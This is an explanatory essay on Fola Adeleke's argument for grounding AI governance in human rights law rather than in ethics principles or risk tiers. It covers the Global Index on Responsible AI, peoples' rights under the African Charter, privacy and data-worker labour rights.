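# Fola Adeleke's case for rights-based AI governance

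## Fola Adeleke's work and the three approaches to governing AI

Fola Adeleke, a lawyer, is the co-founder and executive director of the Global Center on AI Governance (the Center), a research organisation with roots in South Africa that works mainly on African policy. He argues that the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) should be based on international human rights law rather than on voluntary ethics principles or regulation built only on tiers of risk. Rights-based governance starts from the people an AI system affects, the legal rights they already have, and the duties states and companies owe them.

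In the Global Center on AI Governance's *What is AI Governance?* (2024), Rachel Adams, the Center's other founder, distinguishes governance from regulation. She uses "governance" as the broader term, covering laws, strategies and policies as well as the tools companies use to govern themselves, such as impact assessments and ethical principles. By "regulation" she means binding legal instruments. Adeleke's argument is about which of these tools to rely on most.

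### Adeleke, the Center and the Observatory

Adeleke wrote his doctorate on international investment law and human rights at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, and then worked as a Fulbright scholar at Columbia and Harvard, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2024*. The two fields of his doctorate treat companies very differently, because many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a state before an arbitration tribunal, while human rights treaties give people no matching claim against a company that has harmed them. His later research deals with data protection, transparency and corporate accountability. He is an associate professor at the Witwatersrand law school, belongs to the bar of Nova Scotia in Canada, and serves on that province's human rights commission.

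Adams and Adeleke launched the Center in early 2024. Its African Observatory on Responsible AI is older, with a first project period of 2021–2023 (African Observatory on Responsible AI, 2024). Adeleke leads the Observatory as principal investigator, according to a profile on the Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D) website. The Observatory gathers research on AI and inequality, advises governments and trains officials. In 2024 it ran a one-week course on AI and human rights with the University of Pretoria for 50 people from 20 African countries, including policymakers and data protection commissioners. The Center's other main project is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares countries against human rights benchmarks.

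Governments have also asked for his advice. Nigeria's communications minister appointed him to the committee that developed the country's AI strategy, published in August 2024. In South Africa, he joined the working group on the national AI strategy and chairs its workstream on trust and regulation. He was also an expert contributor to a 2025 study of AI, robotics and human rights by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. He attended a workshop on the draft in May 2024 and gave further input that October. These roles don't show which passages, if any, he wrote, so the strategies and the study are weak evidence of his own views.

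### One refused loan

The three approaches are easiest to tell apart when applied to a single case. A woman applies to a private bank for a small business loan. The bank's software scores her application from her income, her address, her mobile phone records and the repayment history of people who resemble her. It rejects her application within seconds, and the bank gives no reason.

Ethics principles are voluntary statements of values for AI, such as fairness and transparency. If the bank has adopted some, they require whatever it chose to write down, perhaps that it test the software for bias and explain decisions in plain language. A conscientious bank may do both years before any parliament legislates on the subject. Still, the applicant depends on the bank's goodwill. She can write to its ethics board or to a newspaper, but she cannot sue on the principles, because courts and tribunals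 offer no remedy for a breach of ethics, as Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, points out. She also cannot be sure what the bank promised, since "fairness" may mean treating identical files identically at one lender and approving men and women at similar rates at another.

Under a risk-based approach, lawmakers sort AI systems by expected harm and set stricter rules for the riskier ones. In Spill's *AI regulation in Africa*, Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u explain that the law bans systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk and sets requirements for those below that line. AI bills in Kenya and Ethiopia follow the model of the EU AI Act. The bank's duties depend on how the law classifies credit scoring. If the law classes it as high risk, the developer or the bank may have to test the software, keep records and assign a person to oversee it, all before the first customer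 applies. A public authority checks the work and can punish failures. This improves on ethics principles because somebody outside the bank has power over it, and the applicant is protected even if she never learns that software refused her. But the bank owes these duties to the authority. Unless the statute also gives her a right to complain, she has no part in enforcing it, and the authority may have nothing to pursue if the bank's tests and records are in order.

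A rights-based approach starts with the loan applicant. In human rights terms, she is the rights-holder, and the state or company that owes her something is the duty-bearer. No treaty gives anyone a right to a loan, and a bank may lawfully turn down a person who cannot repay. The relevant questions are whether the software marked her down because of her sex or ethnicity, or a stand-in for them such as her address, and whether the bank had lawful grounds for using her phone records. It also matters whether she can find out the reasons for the decision, contest them before someone who can reverse it, and obtain redress if she is right (lawyers call this access to remedy). She can enforce her rights herself, in a domestic court or through a data protection authority or human rights commission, wherever national law gives these bodies power over private lenders. If they all fail her, an international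 body may hear her complaint against the state, but not against the bank.

A rights-based approach leaves much of the work to the person refused a loan. She must suspect that something went wrong, find a lawyer, and show a pattern inside software that she cannot inspect. A regulator that can inspect every lender's system may catch discrimination that individual refusals don't reveal. The approaches can be combined, since a risk-based statute can include a right of complaint and a rights-based system needs inspectors. Chatham House argues for human rights law but treats ethics as a complement to it. Adeleke objects to regulation that consists only of risk tiers.

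He has also explored a design that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three approaches. In *Responsible AI Governance in Africa*, Adeleke and Akinwale (2024) examined outcomes-based regulation, in which the government defines the result it wants and the regulated institutions help to design the means. For loans, a government might require that equally creditworthy men and women have the same chance of approval, and leave the method to the banks. Such a rule is rights-based if lawmakers derive the outcome from the right to equality and an applicant can go to court when her bank misses it, but not if they derive it from a target for economic growth. Adeleke and Akinwale centred their approach on sustainable and inclusive development and wanted regulation to stay flexible, which is a looser basis for regulation than a treaty.

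### The law behind the argument

Most of the general law comes from two UN treaties of 1966. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as privacy, fair trial and equality before the law. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, working conditions, social security, health and education. Each treaty binds the states that have ratified it.

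The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981, overseen by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, protects the rights of peoples as well as individuals. Peoples' rights matter when a harm falls on a group, such as a community whose language and livelihood hardly appear in the data a lender used to build its model. In a brief for the African Commission's October 2025 session, Avocats Sans Frontières France, a lawyers' organisation, listed the African Charter among the existing legal instruments that support rights-based digital governance. The organisation added that states implement these instruments unevenly and that most African states have no dedicated AI policy.

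Human rights lawyers divide a state's duties into three kinds. A state must *respect* rights, so a state-owned bank may not use a model that marks women down. It must *protect* people from abuse by others, which requires laws against discrimination by private lenders and somebody to enforce them. It must also *fulfil* rights by providing what people need to use them, such as courts they can afford and a data protection authority whose staff understand scoring software.

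Most of these rights have limits. Chatham House explains the usual test using the right of peaceful assembly. The reviewing body asks whether there was an interference with the right, then whether the interference was lawful, necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim. Under the same test, a law that lets lenders check phone records for fraud might be an acceptable limit on privacy, but a law that lets them keep every applicant's contact list forever probably would not.

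Human rights are harder to apply to companies. The main text on this is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They reaffirm states' duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, and call for remedies where harm occurs. Under that responsibility, the bank should carry out due diligence by looking for the harms its scoring software could do, acting on what it finds and checking whether the changes worked.

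"Responsibility" is a deliberately weaker word than "duty". A treaty binds a state because the state ratified it. Companies do not ratify human rights treaties, and the Guiding Principles are a standard that states endorsed, not a treaty. A bank that ignores them breaks no international law. It has to answer in court only where national law imposes a matching obligation, through a statute on equality, consumer credit, data protection or due diligence. In a country without such statutes, the Guiding Principles are hardly more enforceable than the bank's own code of ethics, and their one advantage over it is that the bank cannot rewrite them.

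The African Observatory on Responsible AI's 2026 *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* raised a version of this worry, warning that governance focused mainly on the state may miss its proper target, the accountability of large corporations across borders. The Observatory asked for a global framework for redress and for red lines grounded in human rights, ideally in a global convention on AI and human and peoples' rights. It acknowledged that such protections would be hard to achieve in the present geopolitical climate. These positions are the Observatory's, and the document lists Adeleke as an attendee of the consultation behind it.

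### What Adeleke signed alone, and what he signed with others

The same care applies to most of the published record. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Research* page lists 66 publications from May 2022 to April 2026, 61 of them from 2024 and 2025. The Center's annual reports list Adeleke as an author of at least nineteen titles, including three he wrote alone.

| Type of text | Dates and examples | Whose position it records |
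|---|---|---|
| Signed by Adeleke alone | Articles on making AI policy in Africa (May 2024) and on AI and international trade (September 2024); a peer-reviewed paper on trust in elections (April 2025); a director's message (2026) | His own |
| Joint texts | At least sixteen, among them the paper on outcomes-based regulation (March 2024), a report on labour protections (December 2024) and one on tech justice (March 2026) | A position he shares with his co-authors |
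| Institutional submissions | The Observatory's submission to the UN (2026) | The organisation's |
| Talks | A conference on AI in regulation, Toronto (February 2026) | His own, where a recording or text exists |

Most of the case therefore rests on joint texts. Adeleke wrote three pieces alone, one each on policymaking, trade and elections, while the work on labour, safety and the design of regulation has several authors. The proposals for a convention and for global redress come from an institution. Talks add very little. The AI in Regulation Conference's *Dr. Fola Adeleke* gives his biography but doesn't describe what he argued in Toronto.

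Joint texts also differ in how much they reveal about any one author. A paper by two people is decent evidence of what each of them thinks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025) has 25 authors from 14 institutions, and Adeleke is seventh on the list. He agreed to put his name to the paper, but attributing any single sentence in it to him would be unsafe.

In the signed message that closes the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026*, Adeleke announced a study of whether enforceable AI laws are feasible in Africa. Kenya is the test case, and GIZ, the German development agency, is funding the study. He clearly takes binding law seriously as a goal, but he treats its feasibility as an open question.

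Public agencies fund much of the Center's work. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund both the Observatory and the Global Index, and GIZ and South Africa's science department are also funders. The Gates Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, contribute too. The Center's first annual report lists Meta as a funder, and the second names Google and Meta as partners that commissioned work. Meta commissioned a study of the state of AI in Africa and a report on aligning AI governance across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. Google commissioned training material for data protection authorities. Adeleke co-authored all three. The Center also plans to hold events with Google on the priorities for South Africa's national AI policy, while it continues to help the South African government write its AI strategy.

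This gives readers a reason to look closely at what the commissioned texts recommend for companies, and to compare those texts with work that public agencies paid for. It doesn't show that a company shaped a conclusion, and a rights-based approach would place heavier obligations on Google and Meta than ethics principles do.

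## Why human rights law and not voluntary ethics principles

Rachel Adams, not Adeleke, has set out the case for human rights law most fully. *Designing a Rights-Based Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, 2022) explains why a planned ranking of countries should be based on human rights. Adams was its sole author, and it appeared two years before she and Adeleke launched the Center, when the project still belonged to Research ICT Africa. Adeleke endorsed her conclusion when he co-wrote the ranking's first edition with six others. That edition cites her paper and defines responsible AI as AI that respects all human rights.

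### The argument step by step

Adams starts from what governments have already agreed to. By her count, over 170 countries have ratified the main human rights treaties, so a campaigner only has to persuade a government that a piece of software discriminates, not that discrimination is wrong. This is the weakest step in the argument, because states have agreed on ethics principles too. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021. Unlike a treaty, however, a recommendation creates no legal duties.

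Human rights law also assigns those duties to particular actors. In Adams's scheme, governments protect rights, governments and businesses respect them, independent bodies and civil society monitor them, and individuals and communities claim them. A principle such as "AI should be transparent" doesn't specify who is responsible, so when software wrongly refuses a loan, the bank, the developer and the regulator can each assume that the principle applies to one of the others.

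Adams also argues that seventy years of human rights practice have clarified what each right means and provided precedents for balancing rights that conflict. For example, fully explaining why a loan was refused might expose other customers' data. If an ethics code lists both transparency and privacy, the company that wrote it decides which gives way. A court has a test for such conflicts and publishes its reasons, which guide later cases.

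The last step is that people can claim their rights and seek redress, which is why Adams calls human rights "an enforceable framework." She concedes that enforcement is often ineffectual where a state has signed a treaty without writing it into national law, but replies that AI ethics has the same weakness and could learn from the oversight bodies set up under human rights law. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers ethics principles, but it does little for people who have no court to go to. In their countries, the advantage of human rights law is reduced to clearer duties and better-defined terms.

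Adeleke also concedes that human rights treaties do not bind companies. This gap is widest in poor countries where multinationals have significant power over the state. Adeleke's example is Facebook's role in the genocide in Myanmar, far from the company's home country. Adeleke offers no solution beyond the UN Guiding Principles and a call to do much more.

The case for human rights law still leaves a role for ethics principles. Adams used the UNESCO Recommendation as the framework for her ranking and proposed translating its values into human rights indicators. On this view, ethics principles can supply the list of concerns, while human rights law determines what each one requires and who must act.

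### How the Global Index turns rights into scores

The ranking became the Global Index on Responsible AI. Adams wanted it to be fair to poor countries, so she borrowed an approach from the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. That treaty lets states realise some rights gradually, using the maximum resources available to them, but requires them to meet a basic minimum immediately. She planned to assess low-, middle- and high-resource countries on separate scales, and to give credit for building capacity as well as for results.

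For the first edition of the index, described in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), one researcher in each country answered 98 questions on each of 19 themes, such as children's rights or public procurement, or 1,862 questions per country. A separate team reviewed the answers. The questions covered three "pillars": government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), government actions, and the work of universities, civil society and companies. Each theme received a score from 0 to 100 on each pillar, and each pillar's score was the average across themes.

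The researchers then adjusted each pillar score using World Bank and Freedom House data on measures such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression, so a law counts for less in a country that rarely enforces its laws. This makes sense as a measure of protection, but it is in tension with the original plan to judge countries relative to their resources, since poor countries often have weak institutions.

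The final step combined the three pillars into one weighted score. The weights can be inferred from Georgia's results, published in *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* by IDFI, a Georgian organisation that worked on the project. Georgia scored 28.30 for frameworks, 7.93 for government actions and 16.69 for non-state work. Its total was 17.83, which placed it 60th out of 138. Weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent reproduce that total exactly, so government frameworks and actions probably make up four-fifths of the score.

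The second edition, published in July 2026, changed the structure.

| | 2024 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 138, of which 41 in Africa | 135, of which 39 in Africa |
| Period of the evidence | November 2021 to November 2023 | November 2023 to September 2025 |
| Dimensions | Human rights; governance; capacities | Public services; ethics and sustainability; inclusion and diversity; labour and skills; trust and safety |
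| Pillars | Government frameworks; government actions; non-state actors | AI policy and its implementation; civil society engagement; enabling conditions |
| Highest-ranked country | Netherlands | Norway |

The new edition distinguishes more sharply between having a rule and implementing it, and its criteria include budgets, oversight bodies and monitoring. So much changed that a country's 2026 and 2024 totals aren't safely comparable.

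### Many commitments, few binding rules

In the 2024 edition, 67% of countries scored 25 points or fewer. Thirty-nine percent of countries had a national AI strategy, but most of these strategies were not enforceable. Of the 34 countries that scored between 25 and 50 points, 79% had a strategy, so having one did not guarantee a good score.

Two years later, the average number of topics that national frameworks cover had risen from 2.5 to 4.7 in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries) and from 8.2 to 11.1 in the Global North, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the Global Center on AI Governance's press release on the 2026 results. The Center points out that the South's average grew faster, by 88% against 35%. But the gap between the two averages widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4.

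Most of the new frameworks are not law. In the Global South, 78% of framework cases are non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North. The researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the South. The average score was about 35 out of 100, with averages of 55 in the North and 27 in the South.

Africa had the lowest regional average, 22. Only Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco scored above the world average. The researchers documented 170 cases across the continent in which a framework covered one of the Index's policy areas, and 21% of these were legally enforceable. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) puts the share of African indicators covered by fully binding frameworks at 4.68% in the same edition. This figure is lower because it also counts the indicators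 with no framework, which make up nearly 80% of the total.

These numbers are good evidence that governments adopt principles and strategies far more readily than law. Someone who shares Adeleke's position will take this as proof that voluntary commitments are a poor substitute for legal duties, but a sceptic can reply that binding law is hardest to obtain in the countries where the Center most wants it.

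The Index also cannot show whether rights-based law reduces harm. Adams and colleagues stated that the 2024 edition did not measure how far AI systems meet responsible standards, what large technology companies do in different countries, or the quality of the frameworks it counted. A country could gain points for passing an excellent law while its lenders still used software that unfairly gave women lower scores. To test whether a law reduces harm, researchers would need to compare the rate of wrongful loan refusals, or a similar harm, before and after the law took effect, ideally also comparing the change with that in a neighbouring country that passed no such law.

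The rankings don't show that rights-based law works better than risk-based law either. Eight of the top ten countries in 2026 belong to the European Union, whose AI Act takes a risk-based approach. The 2026 edition also found credible evidence that governments misused AI in 35 of the 135 countries, which comes closer to measuring harm. But that number depends on how freely journalists and campaigners can work, and a country with no reported misuse may have nobody able to report it.

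### What African human rights law adds

In February 2021, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights resolved to examine what AI and robotics mean for the African Charter. The opening chapter of the resulting 2025 study cites Adeleke's paper with Akinwale for the point that AI can improve governance through better data analysis, not for any claim about rights.

The study's most distinctive material concerns the rights of peoples, in Articles 19 to 24 of the Charter. Article 19 makes all peoples equal and forbids any people to dominate another. The Commission connects it with "data colonialism", the idea that foreign companies extract data from Africans much as colonial powers extracted raw materials, often without proper consent and with little benefit to them. Article 20 protects self-determination, and the Commission thinks a country may lose some of it by depending on foreign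 systems to run its services.

Article 21 goes furthest, giving peoples the right to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources. It obliges states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, particularly by international monopolies, and entitles a dispossessed people to recover its property and receive compensation. The Commission applies this to the rare minerals needed for AI hardware. It finds that companies often extract them on terms that benefit outsiders and impoverish local communities.

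Villagers living beside such a mine have not been refused a loan by an algorithm, and AI companies may hold no data about them, so an ethics code written for software developers is unlikely to mention them. A risk-based law that classifies AI systems by their use would probably not cover them either. Article 21 gives them at least the outline of a claim, but the claim is against their own government for failing to stop the exploitation, not against the mining firm or the company that buys the chips.

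The Commission discusses peoples' rights in general terms. It describes how dependence on foreign technology could undermine sovereignty but does not connect a particular system to a particular people's loss, as a lawyer would need to do to bring a case. The chapter on education is more concrete. Participants at a consultation in Kigali argued that Africa has enough teachers but too few resources to support them, so governments should spend money on better tools for teachers and not on AI to replace them. Here the right to education bears on whether to buy a system at all, which is usually decided before anybody tests it for bias.

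### Too vague, too Western, too individualistic?

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha rejects all three of these criticisms in *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2021). But she argues that human rights will fall short as a basis for AI governance unless lawmakers turn them into specific rules where needed and strengthen the bodies that enforce them.

Her condition is also the best answer to the criticism that human rights law is vague. A bank can't tell from the right to equality whether its model must approve men and women at the same rate, and no treaty will specify this. But ethics principles are at least as vague, and human rights law has legislatures and courts that can settle the question for everyone. Until they do, the criticism remains serious, because a developer who wants to comply today may get more practical help from a technical standard than from a treaty.

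Adams takes seriously the post-colonial objections that rights have a Western history and that granting rights to "humans" assumes a prior decision about who counts as human. She responded with a plan to consult women's groups, indigenous scholars and people from the Global South, and pointed out that researchers from the South led the project. This shows that the Index had a broad range of contributors, but it doesn't address the origin of the rights themselves. The African Charter is a better reply. African states adopted it, and its preamble commits them to eradicate colonialism and neo-colonialism, so an African lawyer who relies on it can hardly be accused of importing a foreign ideology. The Commission sees the technology as the foreign element, because it reflects the cultures and economies of the countries that built it.

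Peoples' rights also answer the complaint about individualism, but someone has to speak for a people, and governments often take that role. The Commission's study treats "data sovereignty" as a protection for both citizens' privacy and the nation, but these aims can conflict. A government that keeps its citizens' data out of the reach of foreign companies may itself spy on them. The Center reports documented cases in Kenya, Ghana and Uganda of AI uses that pose an unacceptable risk. The individual rights in the Charter are the safeguard here, and a rights-based approach that gave them up for the collective would lose much of its purpose.

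### Red lines and flexible frameworks

In its 2026 submission to the UN, the African Observatory on Responsible AI asked for red lines and a global convention but advised against "granular, prescriptive rules". It recommended an inventory of best practices, flexible policy frameworks, and agreement on high-level principles such as fairness, transparency and security.

The requests for red lines and for flexibility are compatible in theory, since a treaty can contain a few absolute prohibitions and leave the rest to national law. The Observatory wants flexibility because it thinks global frameworks wrongly assume that every region faces the same problems. But the flexible part of its proposal consists of the kind of principles that the rights-based argument was meant to replace. The Observatory also asks the UN to mandate enforceable minimum standards and complains that Africa lacks a coherent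 framework of enforceable rules, but it doesn't name any practice in its submission that the red lines would forbid.

The submission came out of a consultation with several dozen people, including Adeleke, officials from South Africa's human rights commission and Uganda's data protection office, four Meta employees and one Google employee. The document does not show who argued for flexibility, so that argument can't be attributed to the companies or to Adeleke.

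Adeleke and Akinwale explored a similar idea elsewhere, a form of outcomes-based regulation that also lets regulated institutions help design it and takes development as its overall aim. A contributor to the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) criticizes African frameworks built around development, including the African Union's AI strategy. The contributor argues that "development" is too loose a concept to classify problems or judge results, and that this looseness lets companies co-author the rules that govern them. The criticism isn't aimed at Adeleke and Akinwale, but their design is open to both objections. It also supports the case for rights, which give a regulator a firmer standard to hold a company to.

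The UN process has not produced a convention so far. Its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the protection of human rights among the recurring themes. The Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* praised the attention to human rights but found "a glaring lack of clarity" about what the Dialogue is for. The next session is in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

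### An international AI bill of human rights

A more ambitious proposal is a new international list of rights for the age of AI. An Oxford University fellowship programme held four closed expert consultations on the idea, the last of them in Pretoria on 15 July 2025, with the Center as a co-sponsor. Ayalew's *Pretoria Consultations* summarises the arguments without attributing them to individual participants.

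Some experts wanted a binding treaty or protocol, because separate rules for each sector could contradict one another. Others doubted that states would agree to one and preferred soft law, such as declarations on how to interpret existing treaties. A third group questioned whether international human rights law is a workable basis while democratic institutions are weakening and technology billionaires are allied with governments. This last objection is more fundamental, because a new treaty may change very little if states are unwilling to enforce the ones they have.

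The participants suggested five rights: access to AI technologies, control over the data that AI systems use, protection from algorithmic bias, human decision-making, and explanation. Critics replied that existing instruments already contain similar principles. They have a good case on human decision-making, since the African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, addresses automated decisions. Access to AI looks more like a new right. Several participants also wanted to hold technology companies accountable under Articles 27 and 28 of the African Charter. That would address the largest gap in the law, but those articles set out duties for individuals, and a court would have to extend them to corporations.

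Adeleke moderated the public panel that closed the day, *Do We Need a New AI Bill of Human Rights?* The speakers were Yuval Shany, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem and Jake Effoduh, and their views are not evidence of what he thinks. Ruttkamp-Bloem, Effoduh and Ayalew also took part in the consultation behind the Observatory's UN submission, so the two events are not independent measures of African opinion.

The soft-law option, a declaration, seems the most achievable, but it would differ from a set of ethics principles only if a body such as the African Commission used it to interpret the Charter. If the Commission relied on it to interpret the right to equality in a complaint about credit-scoring software, for example, the declaration would help to define a duty that the state already has. Otherwise, it would have no more legal force than the UNESCO Recommendation.

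## What equality, privacy, labour rights and access to remedy require

States already owe people duties that apply to AI, with or without a new convention. These are the main treaty articles behind the four rights.

| Right | UN treaty | African treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 26 | African Charter, Articles 2, 3 and 18 |
| Privacy | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 17 | Malabo Convention; nothing in the African Charter |
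| Labour | Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, Articles 6 to 8 | African Charter, Article 15 |
| Remedy | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 2 | African Charter, Article 7 |

The 2026 Global Index figures below come from African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026). Like the earlier figures, they measure government activity more than harm.

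### Equality

A bank discriminates directly if its software deducts points from an applicant because she is a woman. It discriminates indirectly if a rule that looks neutral puts women at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, reads the treaty's ban on discrimination as covering both the purpose and the effect of a rule, so a state has to act even when no programmer meant any harm.

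Most discrimination by AI is probably indirect. Suppose that nine in ten of the bank's past borrowers were men and that its software isn't given applicants' sex. The software may still learn that a long record of mobile payments predicts repayment, which puts women who share a husband's phone at a disadvantage. If it then rejects 30 of every 100 women who would repay, but only 10 of every 100 such men, the bank would have to defend itself by showing that phone records predict default and that no fairer method works nearly as well.

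Deleting sex from the data doesn't solve this and makes the problem harder to find, because nobody can compare the two refusal rates without knowing who the women are. Here equality conflicts with privacy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in privacy reduced fairness, and notes that no framework exists for handling such trade-offs.

Unequal data also affects speakers of languages that rarely appear in it. On a Slovenian test of everyday reasoning, Mistral Medium 3.1, a 2025 model, answered 90% of questions correctly in the standard language and 53% in a regional dialect, according to Stanford HAI. Each question has two possible answers, so 53% is little better than guessing. Newer models may do better, but a benefits chatbot with that weakness would disadvantage the dialect's speakers. In the 2026 Index, 47 of 135 countries had a framework on cultural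 and linguistic diversity in AI, and few required developers to use diverse data.

Since the first edition, 29 more countries have addressed gender, but only 24 of the 55 countries with a framework showed evidence of implementing it. The most recent scores for bias and discrimination in general are from the 2024 edition, in which much of Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia scored below 20 out of 100. Stanford HAI cautions that low scores may reflect an early stage of AI use rather than indifference.

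Adeleke's joint work treats discrimination as part of a wider inequality. He co-wrote *Tech Justice in Africa* (March 2026), a study of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, it argues that legal reform should start from the experiences of workers, communities and activists. That is sensible advice for a legislature, but a judge deciding one woman's case needs narrower guidance.

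The legal argument is harder to make for inequality between countries. The African Observatory on Responsible AI asked the UN for a global fund for computing power in the Global South, particularly in fragile states. It also wants Africans to receive a fair share of the value that developers create from their data. Equality clauses protect people (and, in the African Charter, peoples), but they give no country a claim on another country's data centres. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to international assistance and cooperation, but rich states have long denied that this obliges them to provide any particular aid. The fund therefore depends much more on politics than on law.

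### Privacy

Article 17 of the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The African Charter has no equivalent, which leaves a gap in any AI governance built on it. The Malabo Convention fills part of that gap in the states that have ratified it, and national data protection laws provide most of the day-to-day protection.

These laws generally require a lawful ground for using personal data, such as consent, and limit its use to a stated purpose. AI makes both rules harder to apply. Consent means little when people who refuse can't get a loan. Developers also often discover what a dataset is useful for only after they have it, so it is hard to state the purpose in advance. For example, a phone company may collect call records for billing, and a lender may later want to use them to predict who will repay a loan.

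South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act also restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or other substantial effects, and it mentions creditworthiness by name. A bank can rely on an exception for contracts, but it must then give a refused applicant a chance to object and enough information about the underlying logic to do so. The Act contains no explicit right to an explanation, and a bank might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every refusal.

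The country's Information Regulator enforces the Act and, according to the OECD, can investigate complaints, carry out assessments and issue enforcement notices. A speaker for the Regulator, quoted by ITWeb, admitted that AI had not been foreseen and called it "a new area for us to work in". In July 2025 the Center published a pilot training playbook for the Regulator. It seems to be part of the training project that Google commissioned and Adeleke co-authored, which covers accountability for AI, impact assessments, monitoring and dispute resolution.

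This training meets an obvious need, but it has limits. The Act has no equivalent of the data protection impact assessments that European law requires, so officials who have learned to read one may find that the company never wrote it. Google, which paid for the training, handles the personal data of many South Africans under the Regulator's oversight. Meta's director of privacy policy for the region, a human rights lawyer who earlier led the drafting of African Union norms, sits on the Center's advisory board. A fair test would be whether the training prepares officials to investigate Google and Meta as thoroughly as they would a local bank.

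#### Giving public data to AI developers

Privacy and AI development conflict most when the state holds the data. *The Role of Government as a Provider of Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) examines when and how governments should share data with AI developers. Adeleke was one of nine authors. Ching-Yi Liu and Jhalak Kakkar led the project for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body.

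Two of the four cases went badly or raised serious doubts. In late 2015, the UK's National Health Service agreed to give DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of 1.6 million patients for an app to diagnose acute kidney injury faster. The parties did not follow the existing safeguards, which led to a backlash and sanctions when the public found out. In Nigeria in 2021, the government gave its social protection database to a company whose algorithm identified poor city dwellers for pandemic cash transfers. It also sent data to phone companies, which helped find more recipients. People the algorithm missed lost money they may have needed for food, and they may never have known that an algorithm was involved.

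The other two cases show ways to avoid such transfers. Taiwan's Health Passbook app lets people choose which companies receive their health records, and the government only verifies the companies. In Colombia, the government, an international organisation and farmers' groups pooled non-personal data to build a chatbot that advises on crops.

Adams and colleagues derived eight principles from this work, including public benefit, participation by the people whose data is used, data minimisation, and human rights and privacy. GPAI followed up with a checklist and a practical tool in November 2024. But the project also set out to promote the use of public data for AI and to help governments "reduce their concerns about the risks" of sharing it. A stricter privacy lawyer would first ask whether a state may reuse benefit records for a company's product at all. The cases from Taiwan and Colombia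 are a better answer to that lawyer than the principles are, because the principles don't settle whether public benefit or data minimisation should give way when the two conflict.

The authors had trouble finding public information about such deals, especially in poorer countries. The same problem appears in the 2026 edition of the Index, where only 18% of countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use, the lowest result of any indicator.

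### Labour

The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects fair wages, safe and healthy conditions, and the right to form trade unions. It also recognises a right to work, but not a right to keep a particular job. States have to take steps such as providing vocational training, so a woman whose employer automates her job has a stronger claim to retraining than to getting that job back.

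Data labellers and content moderators have more immediate claims. Labellers tag the images and text from which AI models learn, and moderators view violent or abusive material so that others don't have to. A 2026 May Day essay by the Global Center on AI Governance cites research by the Data Workers' Inquiry that found more psychological distress among African moderators than among moderators elsewhere. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, link the harm to graphic content and describe the unions and advocacy groups that workers have formed in response.

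Adeleke's contribution on labour rights is a joint text, *Navigating Labor Protections in the Era of AI*, which the Global Center on AI Governance's *Research Repository* dates to December 2024. The more recent demands come from institutions. In its UN submission, the African Observatory on Responsible AI called for safe working conditions, fair wages and career prospects, and for action on child labour in the mines that supply minerals for AI. It didn't propose a wage floor or a safety standard. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) is more specific, recommending health standards for high-risk data work, transparent supply chains and ways for workers to bargain together.

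Child labour is the clearest of these issues in law. Every member state of the International Labour Organization (ILO) has ratified its convention against the worst forms of child labour, which include hazardous work. But the mines lack inspection, and buyers don't have to ask where the minerals came from.

Data workers' labour rights depend heavily on who counts as their employer. A labeller may find tasks through a website that treats her as self-employed, and a moderator may work for a contractor while a platform abroad sets the rules. Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* (2026) described a proposed ILO treaty on platform work that would cover online piecework. Before the final talks in June 2026, governments still had to decide whether companies must treat such workers as employees. Such a treaty would help the labeller more than the moderator, who often already has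 an employer, though another company may hold the money.

The main economic objection is that a country that raises its labour standards may lose work to a cheaper one. This is a serious problem for Kenya or Ghana, since companies can move data labelling faster than they can move a factory. This risk is also why GIZ recommends binding international standards, and it suggests that national labour law won't be enough.

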